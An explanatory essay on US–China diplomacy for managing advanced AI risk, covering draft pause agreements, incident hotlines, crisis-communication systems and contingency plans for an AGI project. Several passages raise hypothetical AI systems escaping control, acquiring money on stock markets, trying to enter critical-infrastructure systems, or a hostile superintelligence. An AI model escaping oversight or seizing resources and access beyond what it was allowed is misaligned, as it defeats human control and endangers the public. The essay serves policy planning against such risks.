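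The draft agreement is so strict that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as it would allow. Scher and his co-authors admit that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead, companies would lose a great deal of money, and inspections could leak sensitive information. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. A severe disaster might create that will, but a smaller one would be more likely to help a less strict proposal.

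IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Wagman proposes an agreement on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. Both proposals could be easier to adopt quickly than a worldwide ban. But they come from outside the Chinese government, and Beijing would have more reason to trust a text its own officials had helped write.

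### Leaders who can afford to compromise

A president who wants a deal might still be unable to defend it at home. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published an essay arguing that talk of an "AI race" makes it hard for politicians to cooperate without seeming to give up an advantage. Critics in the United States would accuse a president of giving one up. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China is behind in the most important models and chips, so slowing everyone else down would benefit China. It also rejects the comparison with arms control, because AI is a general technology and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count.

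Brundage and Werner thought President Trump might find a deal easier than many expected. He liked bargaining with individual countries, cared less than his predecessors about spreading liberal values, and had spoken of AI as "the rabbit that gets away". They also advised Washington to reassure Beijing that it did not mean to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Otherwise, they warned, Chinese leaders might neglect safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or rush to build a giant data centre.

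The events of 2026 support only part of this. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Within weeks he proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. Such a proposal was evidently politically acceptable for an American administration, but a pause would be harder unless a disaster changed what voters and Congress would accept. A president can limit the political damage from a concession by keeping it secret, as Kennedy did with his promise to remove US missiles from Turkey, but a promise that inspectors must verify is hard to keep secret.

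Xi does not face elections, but he would not want to appear to accept second place. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. She wants to keep the talks separate from the wider economic contest, which would stop either side from using safety as a bargaining chip. But this could also remove some of the pressure to talk, because trade negotiations brought together the officials who discussed AI in 2026.

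### The first days of a crisis

In the hospital case, the American company's engineers might be the first to know what had happened. Their warning would have to reach the president before Beijing drew its own conclusions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

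The president would then need to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare), Ruhl (2024) proposed a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington could use the line to say that whatever the drone was doing was unintended. In another, China learns that a third country's AI is gathering money on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. Chinese officials could alert Washington, and the two governments might have only minutes to respond.

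Ruhl's other model is the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to communicate about nuclear accidents and to warn each other of planned missile launches. An AI version could require notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. Chinese analysts who saw strange activity during the crisis would then have a better idea of which American projects were under way. Such notices would be harder to agree on politically than a phone line, since they would reveal something about the race even when nothing had gone wrong.

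Lonergan classes the 2026 incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. It does not restrain either country's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification. In the first days after an incident, either government could use it to send a warning, technical details of the escaped system and a request to shut down particular servers. The Center for American Progress also wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing the most advanced AI. Officials could then spend those first days deciding whether the incident met the definition, without first negotiating what counts as a threat.

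By the end of the week, leaders would want options beyond apologising and retaliating. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises RAND's contingency frameworks, which start from the premise that keeping the option of future cooperation open is in America's interest. The paper proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Such planning would give officials something to work from if a president who had opposed cooperation suddenly wanted it, and it does not assume that cooperation is wise today.

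Shocks often reverse a government's plans. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that President George W. Bush had planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of September 2001. But a government can also use a shock to do something it already wanted. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that Washington did this when it overthrew the government of Iraq after those attacks, even though the terrorists who organised them were based mainly in Afghanistan. If the only detailed plan ready after an AI disaster is for a crash programme, a frightened president may well choose it.

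Hastings-Woodhouse asks planners to prepare for several crises that could arise if the US government ran a single central AGI project. She wants the plans to be about as detailed as the nuclear war plan the United States kept from 1961 to 2003.

| Crisis | What Hastings-Woodhouse recommends | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses because its AI is too dangerous | Tell China, ideally provide evidence it can verify, and seek a non-proliferation treaty | The evidence could show China what to build |
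| A nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack the project | Prepare detailed plans for handling threats, including nuclear ones | Washington would need an offer the rival could believe |
| China has reached AGI first, or is about to | Prepare a response to compelling evidence of this | Washington might be asking for limits it had refused while ahead |
| A state steals the model weights | Have emergency plans and negotiate with whoever holds the weights | Nobody can take the copies back |
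| People inside the project try to seize power | Prepare for an emergency shutdown or military intervention | Other governments could mistake troop movements for preparations for war |

She recommends diplomatic steps for a pause, but for a threat of war and a Chinese lead she mostly identifies plans that someone should write. Under the bargaining model, a rival that threatens war because it fears permanent inferiority would want more than a promise of good behaviour, so the plan for a threat of war might have the United States offer to stop the project and allow inspections. That is possible only if the inspection methods already exist.

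A mistaken belief that China was ahead could be as dangerous as a real Chinese lead. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. She would therefore keep the analysts who track China separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

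### Would the preparations work?

Beijing might not answer a crisis line. Ruhl admits that China ignored such lines during the 2023 balloon incident, but sees this as a stronger reason to build a shared habit of using them. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because Chinese leaders have sometimes kept silent deliberately, and regular contact cannot make them want to talk. Regular contact may help more if the silence comes from confusion, as it partly did in 2001, since technical staff could keep exchanging facts while the leaders decided what to do. Washington could also promise to send a written warning whether or not anyone picked up the phone, so that Beijing would have the information even if it chose not to reply.

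A frank warning can give a rival useful information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help train it to do so. Research into how models work has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips. During an emergency, Washington might also have to reveal which of its safeguards had failed when its own networks were vulnerable.

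Officials can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand what to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests considering whether cooperation advances dangerous capabilities, exposes sensitive information or gives the other side a chance to do harm. By these criteria, agreeing on a common definition of an incident and sharing a list of infected addresses look fairly safe, but sharing the model's weights or the exact method of its escape does not. The American pause is the hardest case, because evidence strong enough to convince Beijing of the danger might also convince it that the system was worth having.

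The objection that waiting may mean acting too late is the most serious, because planning cannot guarantee a warning shot. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the first unmistakable sign of a hostile superintelligence might arrive after people could no longer stop it. Delay also makes an agreement harder to verify. Scher and his co-authors warn that more chips may spread worldwide and that AI may begin to improve itself rapidly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so Washington could not rely on pausing alone once the danger was obvious.

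Brundage and Werner therefore wanted to negotiate before Beijing had fully mobilised its industry for AI. Leaders who are not yet frightened may not be willing to do that, but much of the preparation does not require a treaty. RAND researchers argue that US–China cooperation on AGI will not emerge by itself and that diplomats should start laying the groundwork now. While both countries continue to race, scientists can test verification methods and officials can agree on who will answer crisis calls.
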